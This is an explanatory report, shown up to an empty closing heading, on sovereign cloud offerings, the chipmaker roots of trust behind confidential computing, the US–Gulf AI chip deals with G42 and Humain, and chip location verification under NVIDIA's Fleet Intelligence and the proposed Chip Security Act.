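| Service | Operator | Who holds the keys | Who verifies | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon subsidiaries in Germany, with staff who live in the EU | Amazon provides key services and HSMs that customers can use | Amazon's key service can do it | Amazon's Nitro system; Amazon's launch announcement names no processor maker |
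| Azure with external keys | Microsoft | The customer, for stored data only | Microsoft, or another party the customer trusts | AMD or Intel for confidential virtual machines |
| IONOS confidential virtual machines | IONOS, a German company | The customer | The customer | AMD |

Amazon has gone furthest of the three in preparing to be cut off from the United States. Its *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) says the new cloud is physically separate from Amazon's other clouds and could run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, authorised staff who live in the EU could use a copy of the source code to maintain the cloud. These are useful precautions against a sudden interruption. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* notes that Amazon is gradually moving to a workforce of EU citizens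 and has promised in its contracts that its staff cannot access workloads on Nitro.

But the German subsidiaries belong to Amazon, so a customer who fears an American order has to trust one American company as both operator and hardware maker. Even with the source code, the European staff could not sign new firmware without the signing keys. Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, nevertheless welcomed the service in Amazon's announcement. She said the BSI had contributed to the design, and described a dual strategy of strengthening European industry and adapting foreign products so that Europe can use them securely and independently. The BSI therefore considers an American provider acceptable if it operates a separate European service with suitable safeguards.

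Microsoft offers customers more control over keys but runs more of the operation itself. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* promises that staff living in Europe will approve and monitor all remote access by its engineers to systems that hold European customers' data. Customers can attach HSMs from makers such as Thales in France and Utimaco in Germany. If they use Microsoft's standard HSM service instead, their keys also depend on an American root of trust, because Microsoft protects that service with Intel's SGX. If their virtual machines run on Intel processors too, both the workload and the service that guards its keys depend on Intel's signature.

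Microsoft and Google also supply software to partner clouds that European companies run. heise online's *Sovereign by customer request* describes Microsoft's partner clouds, which are Delos in Germany, owned by SAP, and Bleu in France, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini. S3NS, a Thales company, runs Google's cloud software in France. It is harder for the US government to enlist the local staff, and they can delay a suspicious update. But these clouds still need regular updates from Microsoft or Google, and those that use Intel or AMD processors have the same root of trust as Azure.

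IONOS gives customers the most control over attestation. Its reports cover the virtual firmware, the operating system's kernel and the start-up files, which is more than Eisoldt and colleagues found at most of the large American clouds in 2025. IONOS publishes an open-source verifier but says it cannot run it for customers, because it would then be deciding when to release their keys. Customers still have to trust AMD, although IONOS tells them they need not trust the network, the host or IONOS itself.

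European AI operators usually run NVIDIA hardware. Mistral, the French AI company, and Deutsche Telekom have both built large computing sites around NVIDIA GPUs. No American parent company can order either of them to hand over data or turn off the machines, which is a considerable advantage over Azure or Amazon. But their customers don't necessarily hold their own keys or run their own verifier, so a ministry would have to ask for both in its contract. Mistral also works with American clouds, and Amazon lists both Mistral and NVIDIA among the launch partners of its European service.

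Sovereign Cloud Stack, a German open-source project for building clouds that do not depend on a single provider, made a similar choice. Leberecht and Kronlage-Dammers (2023) explain in *Confidential Computing in digital sovereign environments* that the project decided to support Intel's SGX first because it was the most mature technology. Intel, where Leberecht worked, had already done much of the programming and supplied the hardware. They write that confidential computing can strengthen the sovereignty of a digital service, but do not discuss who controls Intel's signing keys.

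## What assurances do the Gulf chip deals contain, and who gives them to whom?

Gulf buyers give most of the published assurances in the chip deals to the US government. It wants to know whether an Emirati or Saudi company will let Chinese customers use American chips, or fail to protect the chips and the models on them from theft. The US government is therefore the relying party, and the Gulf company has to supply the evidence. In Europe, a ministry buying American technology usually wants to know whether an American company could read its data. The United States has made Gulf buyers few public promises in return, and the main one is to keep selling them chips.

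### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join the board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, which jointly give binding assurances to both the American and Emirati governments. According to Microsoft, it requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Microsoft consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress while drafting it and made changes they suggested.

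TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that G42 removed Huawei's equipment from its operations before the deal, and that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Neither company appears to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what Microsoft may inspect or whether the UAE can check anything about Microsoft.

Microsoft also needed export licences for the GPUs in its own Emirati data centres. Under the Biden administration it brought in the equivalent of 21,500 NVIDIA A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of far fewer but much faster GB300s. Microsoft calls the safeguards behind the later licences stringent but does not list them. US law generally keeps the details of export licences confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that release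 is in the national interest, so the most specific terms of all these deals are probably not public.

Emirati institutions use this cloud for sensitive work. G42's subsidiary Core42 sells a "sovereign controls platform" built on Azure, which First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest bank, agreed to use. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi in landmark AI-cloud partnership with Microsoft, G42* describes a similar service for the emirate's government. Microsoft's announcement does not specify whether Core42 or the customer holds the encryption keys. Even if one of them does, both the cloud company and the chipmakers are American, and attestation protects a customer least against the US government when both are.

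### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced an AI partnership and a five-gigawatt data centre campus. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out the roles. G42 builds the campus and runs it with several American companies. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers may use the computing, and the two governments will check customers together. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further, saying that American companies would operate the data centres.

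The Commerce Department's shorter summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, refers to joint commitments and robust US security standards but does not list the commitments. It gives the governments 30 days to set up a working group. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* cites widespread reports in the American press that the UAE could import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year until 2027, and perhaps until 2030.

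The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as part of a programme to help governments build sovereign AI capability "in coordination with the U.S. government". The UAE gets a cluster on its own territory, nationwide access to ChatGPT and help using OpenAI's tools in government and health care. But it could not keep the AI running without American consent, because two American companies will operate the cluster and one of them owns the models.

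For several months American companies also seemed likely to own most of the chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (October 2025) reported that the US government had approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States. G42 responded by publicising its security and insisting that it could safely own advanced chips, not just house them.

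Ownership matters for attestation because a company that only provides the building and power for an American operator does not choose the software, run the verifier or control the release of keys.

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department was still discussing with them. It promised to monitor compliance but did not publish the requirements. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* discussed publicising them as part of a clearer roadmap for exports to the Gulf.

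### G42's controlled environment

G42 keeps American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, described regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). He did not name the auditors or explain what they may see.

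Semafor reports that G42 screens customers, workers and visitors at the sites, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there. The company separates the computing equipment from the cameras and cooling systems, so that an intruder cannot use a flaw in one to reach the other. It also collects extensive data on what happens inside, partly to spot customers who might be training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. These measures are mostly meant to keep the wrong people away from the chips. They would help against theft and smuggling, but American officials have to rely on G42 or an auditor to know that they are working.

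In February 2026, G42 announced plans to give regulators more direct evidence through a *common operating picture*, a shared view of where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. It would verify the chips' location and use cryptography to track their use down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised the plan at a congressional hearing the next day. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes him as saying it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. Helberg stressed that the company was acting voluntarily.

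Attestation could supply some of this information, and American officials would have little reason to doubt an American chipmaker's signature. But G42 would have to connect each attestation report to its own customer records and would need another way to establish the chips' location, which the next section covers. G42's announcement does not use the word "attestation" or say who would check the evidence.

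It is also unclear how much of the system exists. A G42 press release in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* credited a common operating picture with helping to secure the November 2025 licences, but three months later G42 announced only that it intended to build one. The State Department's account of a meeting on March 26, 2026, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), described the controlled environment as already operational but said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the common operating picture a pilot, but describes it as if it already tracked every token. The State Department's more cautious description is the safer guide to the system's status that spring.

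If G42 completes the system, American officials could learn a lot about Emirati computing, including which ministries use it and how heavily. A careful design could limit this by keeping prompts and answers private while proving that an approved customer ran approved software. G42 has promised to protect the integrity of workloads but has not published what it would withhold from the US government.

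### The easing of July 10, 2026

In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE out of two restricted groups and into Country Group A:5, which contains many close American allies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also lists the organisations in the UAE that may receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a licence | Time limit |
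|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | Expires April 6, 2027, unless the department gives notice otherwise |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | Only if the department approves them individually | Depends on the approval |

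This makes government agencies considerably more independent. A ministry can now buy American chips, put them in its own building and run its own key service without an American operator. It would still depend on the chipmakers' roots of trust, but ordering a cloud company to help would no longer be enough for the US government to use a false attestation report.

G42 and Core42, by contrast, must apply to keep their approval if they have not become US companies by April 6, 2027. The rule does not specify what would make them US companies. TNW reports, citing Bloomberg, that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that creating a new company in the United States is another option. G42 did not comment, and nobody had made a final decision.

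If G42 became a US company, it would be a worse operator for an Emirati ministry that fears the US government. Washington can already put commercial pressure on G42, but it has much clearer legal authority over US companies, so it could then give orders to both the operator and the chipmaker. The European Commission's proposed level 3 would instead require European control of the operator. Washington and the Commission evidently both consider control of the operator important, even when everyone uses the same chips.

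The rule does not require attestation, set terms on encryption keys, or make the common operating picture a condition of G42's approval. Conditions in earlier licences presumably still apply to the chips G42 bought under them, and general American restrictions on who may use chips and for what purpose remain in force. But the department gave up its chance to add new security conditions to each licence for G42's purchases.

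Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in exchange for relaxing the controls. The Commerce Department's stated reasons, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, included the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and its renewed commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. These returns are substantial, but none of them helps American officials establish who is using a GPU in Abu Dhabi.

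Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the criticism as inaccurate. Core42 argued that the change would strengthen AI security. G42 promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards". Its approval expires in April 2027, so it has good reason to keep that promise at least until then. In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule on remote access to American chips through data centres in third countries, so interest in G42's customers is likely to continue.

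The UAE's access to American AI chips is much less secure than its new status might suggest. The Commerce Department put the July rule into effect the day it first released the text. Export rules of this kind need no public consultation, so the department could probably restore restrictions just as quickly. The State Department has reaffirmed the UAE's continued access, but only "with demonstrable security compliance". No comparable public commitment covers firmware updates or attestation collateral, which an Emirati owner would need for as long as it used the chips.

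### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's deal is simpler and much less well documented. The kingdom backs Humain, which wants to build data centres and sell AI services. The 35,000 Blackwell chips approved in November 2025 were worth about $1 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO. Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 NVIDIA chips, so the approval covered about 6 per cent of its plan. Humain was also planning a data centre project with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

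The Commerce Department's statement describes Humain's obligations in the same words as G42's. It does not name the sites, the operators or anyone who may audit them. The July 2026 rule covers only the UAE, so Saudi Arabia does not get the same easier treatment.

The published terms for the main groups of chips compare as follows.

| Chips | Who owns or builds the site | Who operates it | What oversight is public |
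|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's in the UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | US licence conditions and the agreement with G42, without full texts |
| Stargate UAE | G42 builds it | OpenAI and Oracle | Audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments |
| G42's own | G42 | G42 | The same, with a monitoring system planned for American officials |
| Humain's | Not in the US approval | Not in the US approval | The Commerce Department monitors compliance |

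None of the main official announcements of these deals mentions attestation or specifies who holds the encryption keys. Neither side, then, has publicly used attestation to reassure Emirati or Saudi customers about American access. The sites may still use it, since NVIDIA's GPUs support it, the licences may well require it, and a developer such as OpenAI has good reason to protect its models with it.

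### Local control, data embassies and other suppliers

The Gulf states care about foreign access to their data. Semafor traces G42's work on secure systems partly to the CLOUD Act, which the UAE and other countries saw as weakening their sovereignty over data. Core42's controls on top of Azure are one response. They may satisfy Emirati regulators and limit what Microsoft's ordinary staff can do, but they do not change who signs the processor's attestations.

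Another response is the *data embassy*, a data centre in one country that holds another country's data under the owner's law. In the best-known example, Luxembourg agreed in 2017 to treat the servers holding copies of Estonia's state records much like an embassy's premises. Bahrain adopted a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers keep data in its data centres under their own countries' laws. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. One type of data embassy in the draft would give a foreign government a data centre for its exclusive use, with privileges agreed between the two states. Another would let a Saudi provider host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign country.

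Under these laws, Bahrain or Saudi Arabia promises its foreign guests that it will limit its own legal power over their data, which makes its data centres more attractive to foreign customers. The promise does not restrain the US government. If a guest state rents American-run servers in Riyadh, its agreement with Saudi Arabia does not release the American company from American law. A data embassy could even give American courts more authority over a Saudi site if the guest is the United States or a customer chooses American law.

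A guest state would want attestation to check that its Saudi host had not altered the software. With American chips, that check would rely on an American signature. This may suit a government that trusts Washington more than Riyadh, but it would not suit one that wants independence from both.

Buying chips from a non-American company would address the root of trust more directly, but G42's known alternatives to NVIDIA, which Semafor lists as AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are all American. They may give G42 a better price or shorten its wait for NVIDIA's products, and using several would make it less dependent on any one company's signing keys, but the Commerce Department can still restrict them all. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese connections in ordinary cloud services, where Huawei opened a Riyadh region in 2023, although a Huawei cloud cannot replace hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA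 GPUs.

### Trust in the root or a price for supply

The UAE's statements suggest that it has accepted the American root of trust. The embassy quotes Al Otaiba: "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." G42 built its Emirati data centres exclusively with Western equipment to avoid a Chinese backdoor, and Semafor reports no similar precaution against an American one.

The UAE may also see little extra danger in trusting American chips, because it already depends on the United States for its defence. Al Otaiba compared the AI partnership with the advanced American weapons that the UAE operates. A government that relies on American-made aircraft and missile defences needs American parts, software and goodwill in a war. If Washington turned against the UAE, losing that support would be a more urgent problem than the signing keys in its AI servers. France builds its own fighter aircraft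 and nuclear weapons, so it would lose more independence by relying on American keys and has more reason to worry about them.

The order of events suggests that G42 gave assurances in exchange for American investment and chips. G42 removed Huawei's equipment and then received Microsoft's investment. It promoted its security controls after Washington left it out of an export deal, and it was still waiting for most of its chips when it offered American officials a view into its clusters. The reported talks about American ownership came after the July rule set a deadline. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the Gulf agreements as combining the region's money and ambitions with American technology and expertise, which fits this kind of exchange.

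The UAE has made this kind of bargain before. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, in return for American cooperation on civilian nuclear power. It also obtained an understanding that the United States would not offer the UAE's neighbours better terms. The UAE judged that access to reactors and American technology was worth more than keeping the option to enrich and reprocess. Its promise did not mean that it thought its own enrichment would be unsafe.

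On balance, the need for chips explains the deals better than trust in American attestation does. The UAE objected to American powers over data but later offered American officials close oversight of its computing. The simplest explanation is that it needed chips that only American companies could supply in such numbers. Its deals contain no published judgement that an American root of trust is safe for Emirati secrets. The government agencies that can now buy chips freely could provide better evidence. The armed forces would show real trust in the root if they put their most sensitive work on servers that release keys based on an American signature, when they could keep that work on isolated machines.

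The distinction matters most if another country begins to sell comparable chips in large numbers. A buyer that gave assurances only to secure supply would then have reason to reconsider them. But by then the UAE may have moved its government services to Azure, built gigawatts of data centres around NVIDIA's software and sold control of G42 to American shareholders. A monitoring agreement is fairly easy to end, but buying back a national AI company would require its American owners to sell and might need US government approval.

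## How did export controls come to rely on attestation?

American officials wanted to know where exported AI chips were. The chips could already prove their identity to a distant computer by signing a reply, and timing that reply gives a rough limit on how far away the chip is. Researchers proposed using this for export controls in 2024, and members of Congress introduced a bill on it in 2025. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that buy GPUs and rent out the computing) outside the United States to use its location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence. Before that, G42 had voluntarily offered to show American officials where its chips were.

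An export licence names a destination, but a buyer can resell a server or ship it elsewhere. At a Senate hearing on December 3, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with the company's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times. He insisted that the company had obeyed US export law and never knowingly diverted chips.

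### How a signed reply limits a chip's location

*Location verification* usually relies on computers at known locations, called landmark servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip sold for use in Malaysia. A landmark sends the chip a message containing a nonce, the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity, and the landmark measures the delay. As in ordinary attestation, the nonce and the signature prevent anyone from preparing the reply in advance or sending it from a different chip.

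The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* predicts that location checks will use the remote attestation that advanced chips already support, and mentions a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. GPS would be more precise, but Transformer notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so

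maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 5 ms therefore means the chip is at most about 500 km from the landmark. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables don't run in straight lines, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip is 100 km from the landmark. Light makes the round trip in 1 ms, but if everything else adds 4 ms, the 5 ms total shows only that the chip is within 500 km. A circle of that radius has 25 times the area of one with a radius of 100 km. The landmark can improve the estimate by sending many messages and using the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. It can also subtract the chip's signing time, but this is safe only if no chip could have signed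 faster.

A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, the smuggler would have to copy its signing key to a machine near the landmark (a later section covers key extraction). A cautious regulator would also allow for radio links and newer hollow fibres, which carry signals at close to 300 km per ms. The same 5 ms would then put the chip at most 750 km from the landmark.

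This is precise enough for many export controls. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 20 ms over ordinary fibre cannot be in mainland China. On the stricter assumption about speed, the reply would have to arrive within about 13 ms. A data centre in southern Malaysia should normally reply within a few milliseconds, so it would pass either test. Bangkok is harder because it is only about 800 km from the Chinese province of Yunnan, so a reply would have to arrive within 8 ms over fibre to rule out China. If a congested link added 10 ms, a chip in Thailand would fail the test.

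AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good location accuracy worldwide. It also quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks the necessary firmware update would not be much work for NVIDIA.

Another method is to have the machines in a data centre check that they are still near each other. A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that a smuggler would then have to move the whole group. This method reveals less about the operator to outsiders, because it shows that the machines are still together but not where they are. It would help most against the theft of a few servers, and much less against an owner who secretly relocates the whole cluster.

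### Accuracy, cost and value

The most thorough recent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University published in September 2026. They compared methods on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether the result can be verified, and found timed replies and physical inspections the most feasible. Timed replies were more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in, and cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

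Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so achieving this accuracy requires knowing all the other delays very precisely. Even then, location verification could not reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

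Cost estimates have become more cautious. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a software-only system and thought it would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible "but non-trivial". CSET's preferred system also includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, which probably explains part of the difference.

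CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that it has significant shortcomings which have had too little attention. An obvious one is that a smuggled chip's new owner can keep it off the internet, so that it never replies to location checks but still works. The regulator then knows only that the chip has not replied, and somebody has to visit the site to find out whether the cause is smuggling, a broken server or a cautious network administrator blocking the connection.

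This also requires knowing where each chip is supposed to be. Chips may change hands several times, so CSET wants a single body to track their intended locations and report any that are elsewhere. The job could go to the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

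### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

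One of them was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. He had earlier told Reuters that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed. He then wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

Supporters of the bill now emphasise that it does not require anything like the second measure. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or *geofencing*, which disables a chip outside an approved area. The Center says the bill therefore forbids kill switches, but the clause only stops the Commerce Department from using this law to demand one. A chipmaker could still build one, and Congress could still require one later.

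The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Its definition of a security mechanism, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to require such mechanisms, longer than the 2025 version allowed. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections may be predictable, which would give an owner time to hide evidence.

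Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) lists "company attestations" as another option in the bill. This appears to mean a company's own declaration about where its chips are, which proves much less than a report signed by a chip. The strictest option is for a GPU to signal its location when it comes online.

The choice between these options matters a great deal to a government with an isolated data centre. The Center for AI Safety says on-site audits would protect such sites, which cannot answer a landmark over the internet. Commentators disagree about who would choose the method. Heritage says companies would, with the Commerce Department able to add other methods, while Rehman says the department would. If Rehman is right, the department could insist on timed replies, and a ministry might have to open a connection it had deliberately avoided.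 Audits also have a drawback, since they let outside inspectors into the building.

As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law. It is one of three chip bills that could be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that on December 3 Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip restrictions. The Korea Times also reports bipartisan support for the Act. Its chances therefore look good, though negotiators can still change the text or leave it out.

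### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional service for monitoring GPUs, which it first presented as an aid to running data centres. The customer installs a program that sends data about the GPUs to a portal that NVIDIA hosts. Reuters reported that month that the software used the GPUs' confidential computing features, and that the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers would give a chip's rough location. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), NVIDIA confirmed that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling.

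*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a free service, also available as open source, that maps a company's GPUs, monitors their health and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. Most of this data is useful to an operator, but some is also useful to a government.

| Data | Why an operator wants it | What else it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and integrity of each GPU | To find altered or faulty systems | Exactly which chips the company has |
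| Location | To keep an inventory of its sites | Whether chips have left the approved country |
| Use and power consumption | To control costs and find idle machines | When somebody is running a very large job |
| Temperatures and errors | To replace failing parts early | Very little |
| Software versions and settings | To keep machines consistent | Which machines lack security fixes |

The customer sees the data in a dashboard, and NVIDIA also has it because it hosts the portal. NVIDIA's announcement of the new requirement describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their products "for BIS audits", which suggests that customers will show BIS the results on request rather than give it a live feed. The announcement does not specify which data neoclouds have to send, how long NVIDIA keeps it, or whether BIS can also get it directly from NVIDIA. A neocloud might be able to satisfy an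 audit with only identities and locations, but NVIDIA has not promised that the neocloud can withhold the rest.

NVIDIA says the software only reads data and cannot change how a GPU works, and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. China's cyber regulator had accused the company of building location tracking and remote shutdown into its chips (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Outsiders can check part of NVIDIA's claims by reading the agent's published source code to see whether it accepts commands. They cannot check the GPU's secret firmware this way, or what NVIDIA does with the data it receives.

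NVIDIA could still pressure an operator by refusing to sell it more chips or revoking its GPUs' certificates, though it has not announced that it will revoke the certificates of GPUs that fail a location check.

### The November 2026 rules

Location verification cannot detect a Chinese company that rents chips in another country, because those chips never move. BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that it announced on November 16, 2026, and put into effect three days later. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if it supplies companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 points under American export rules, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until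 February 17, 2027, to comply.

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. NVIDIA supports the rule but wants Congress to give it a statutory basis, which suggests BIS's existing legal authority over rented computing is open to question.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows why American officials want to check both locations and customers. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, summarises the New York Times's reporting on the case. NVIDIA certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and very little money. Megaspeed then got a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers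 shipped them without a licence because on paper Megaspeed was a Singapore company. The US government is investigating whether chips went on to China, and Huang has said that NVIDIA did not know of any diversion at the time.

If chips left Megaspeed's data centres for China, Fleet Intelligence could have shown that they were missing. But any chips that stayed in Southeast Asia while Alibaba used them remotely would have passed every location check. To find those, an official would have had to ask which company was paying for the computing and who ultimately owned that company.

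Faisal relays a report in The Information that NVIDIA now also requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any GPUs. NVIDIA declined to comment and has not published these terms. If the report is right, NVIDIA will know both where a neocloud's chips are and whom they serve, which is considerably more than it could learn from attestation alone.

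NVIDIA's requirement of November 30 covers a wider area than the new licence rule, because it applies to neoclouds anywhere outside the United States. It is also a company policy, so a neocloud cannot challenge it as it could a government rule. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, claimed that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners. NVIDIA has given no start date for the wider requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

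Fleet Intelligence so far covers just over 100,000 data centre GPUs, a small share of the millions NVIDIA has sold.

### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA had taken a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, the company's representatives never put anything in writing but responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

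Foster wants the bill to pass, so there is reason for some caution about this account of private conversations. But NVIDIA's conduct supports it. AI Frontiers reports that the company had already acknowledged it could develop a system to send limited information on location and configuration. Eighteen days after the interview appeared, NVIDIA said it would require foreign companies to use such a system. That makes it hard for the industry to argue that estimating the location of a cooperative customer's GPU is infeasible.

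The association's objection is still partly valid against a wider mandate. A neocloud that wants more chips from NVIDIA has good reason to install the agent and keep it running, but a smuggler doesn't. CSET's warning about limitations applies mostly to owners who don't cooperate. The bill would also cover chips from other companies, some of which may have less experience with attestation than NVIDIA.

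Some critics doubt that tracking can work at scale even when owners cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, because chips sit inside devices, which sit inside servers, often in infrastructure with several layers of owners and operators. The Megaspeed case shows that context matters, but the argument is less persuasive against tracking altogether, because a signed reply comes from the chip itself, whichever server contains it.

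Advocates also present the bill as fairly gentle on customers. The Center for AI Safety points out that companies would prove where their chips are, rather than the government tracking them. This makes some difference to an American company that trusts its own courts and regulators, but it might matter much less to a European operator, which would still be sending the proof to an American company or to American officials.

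### How foreign operators are affected

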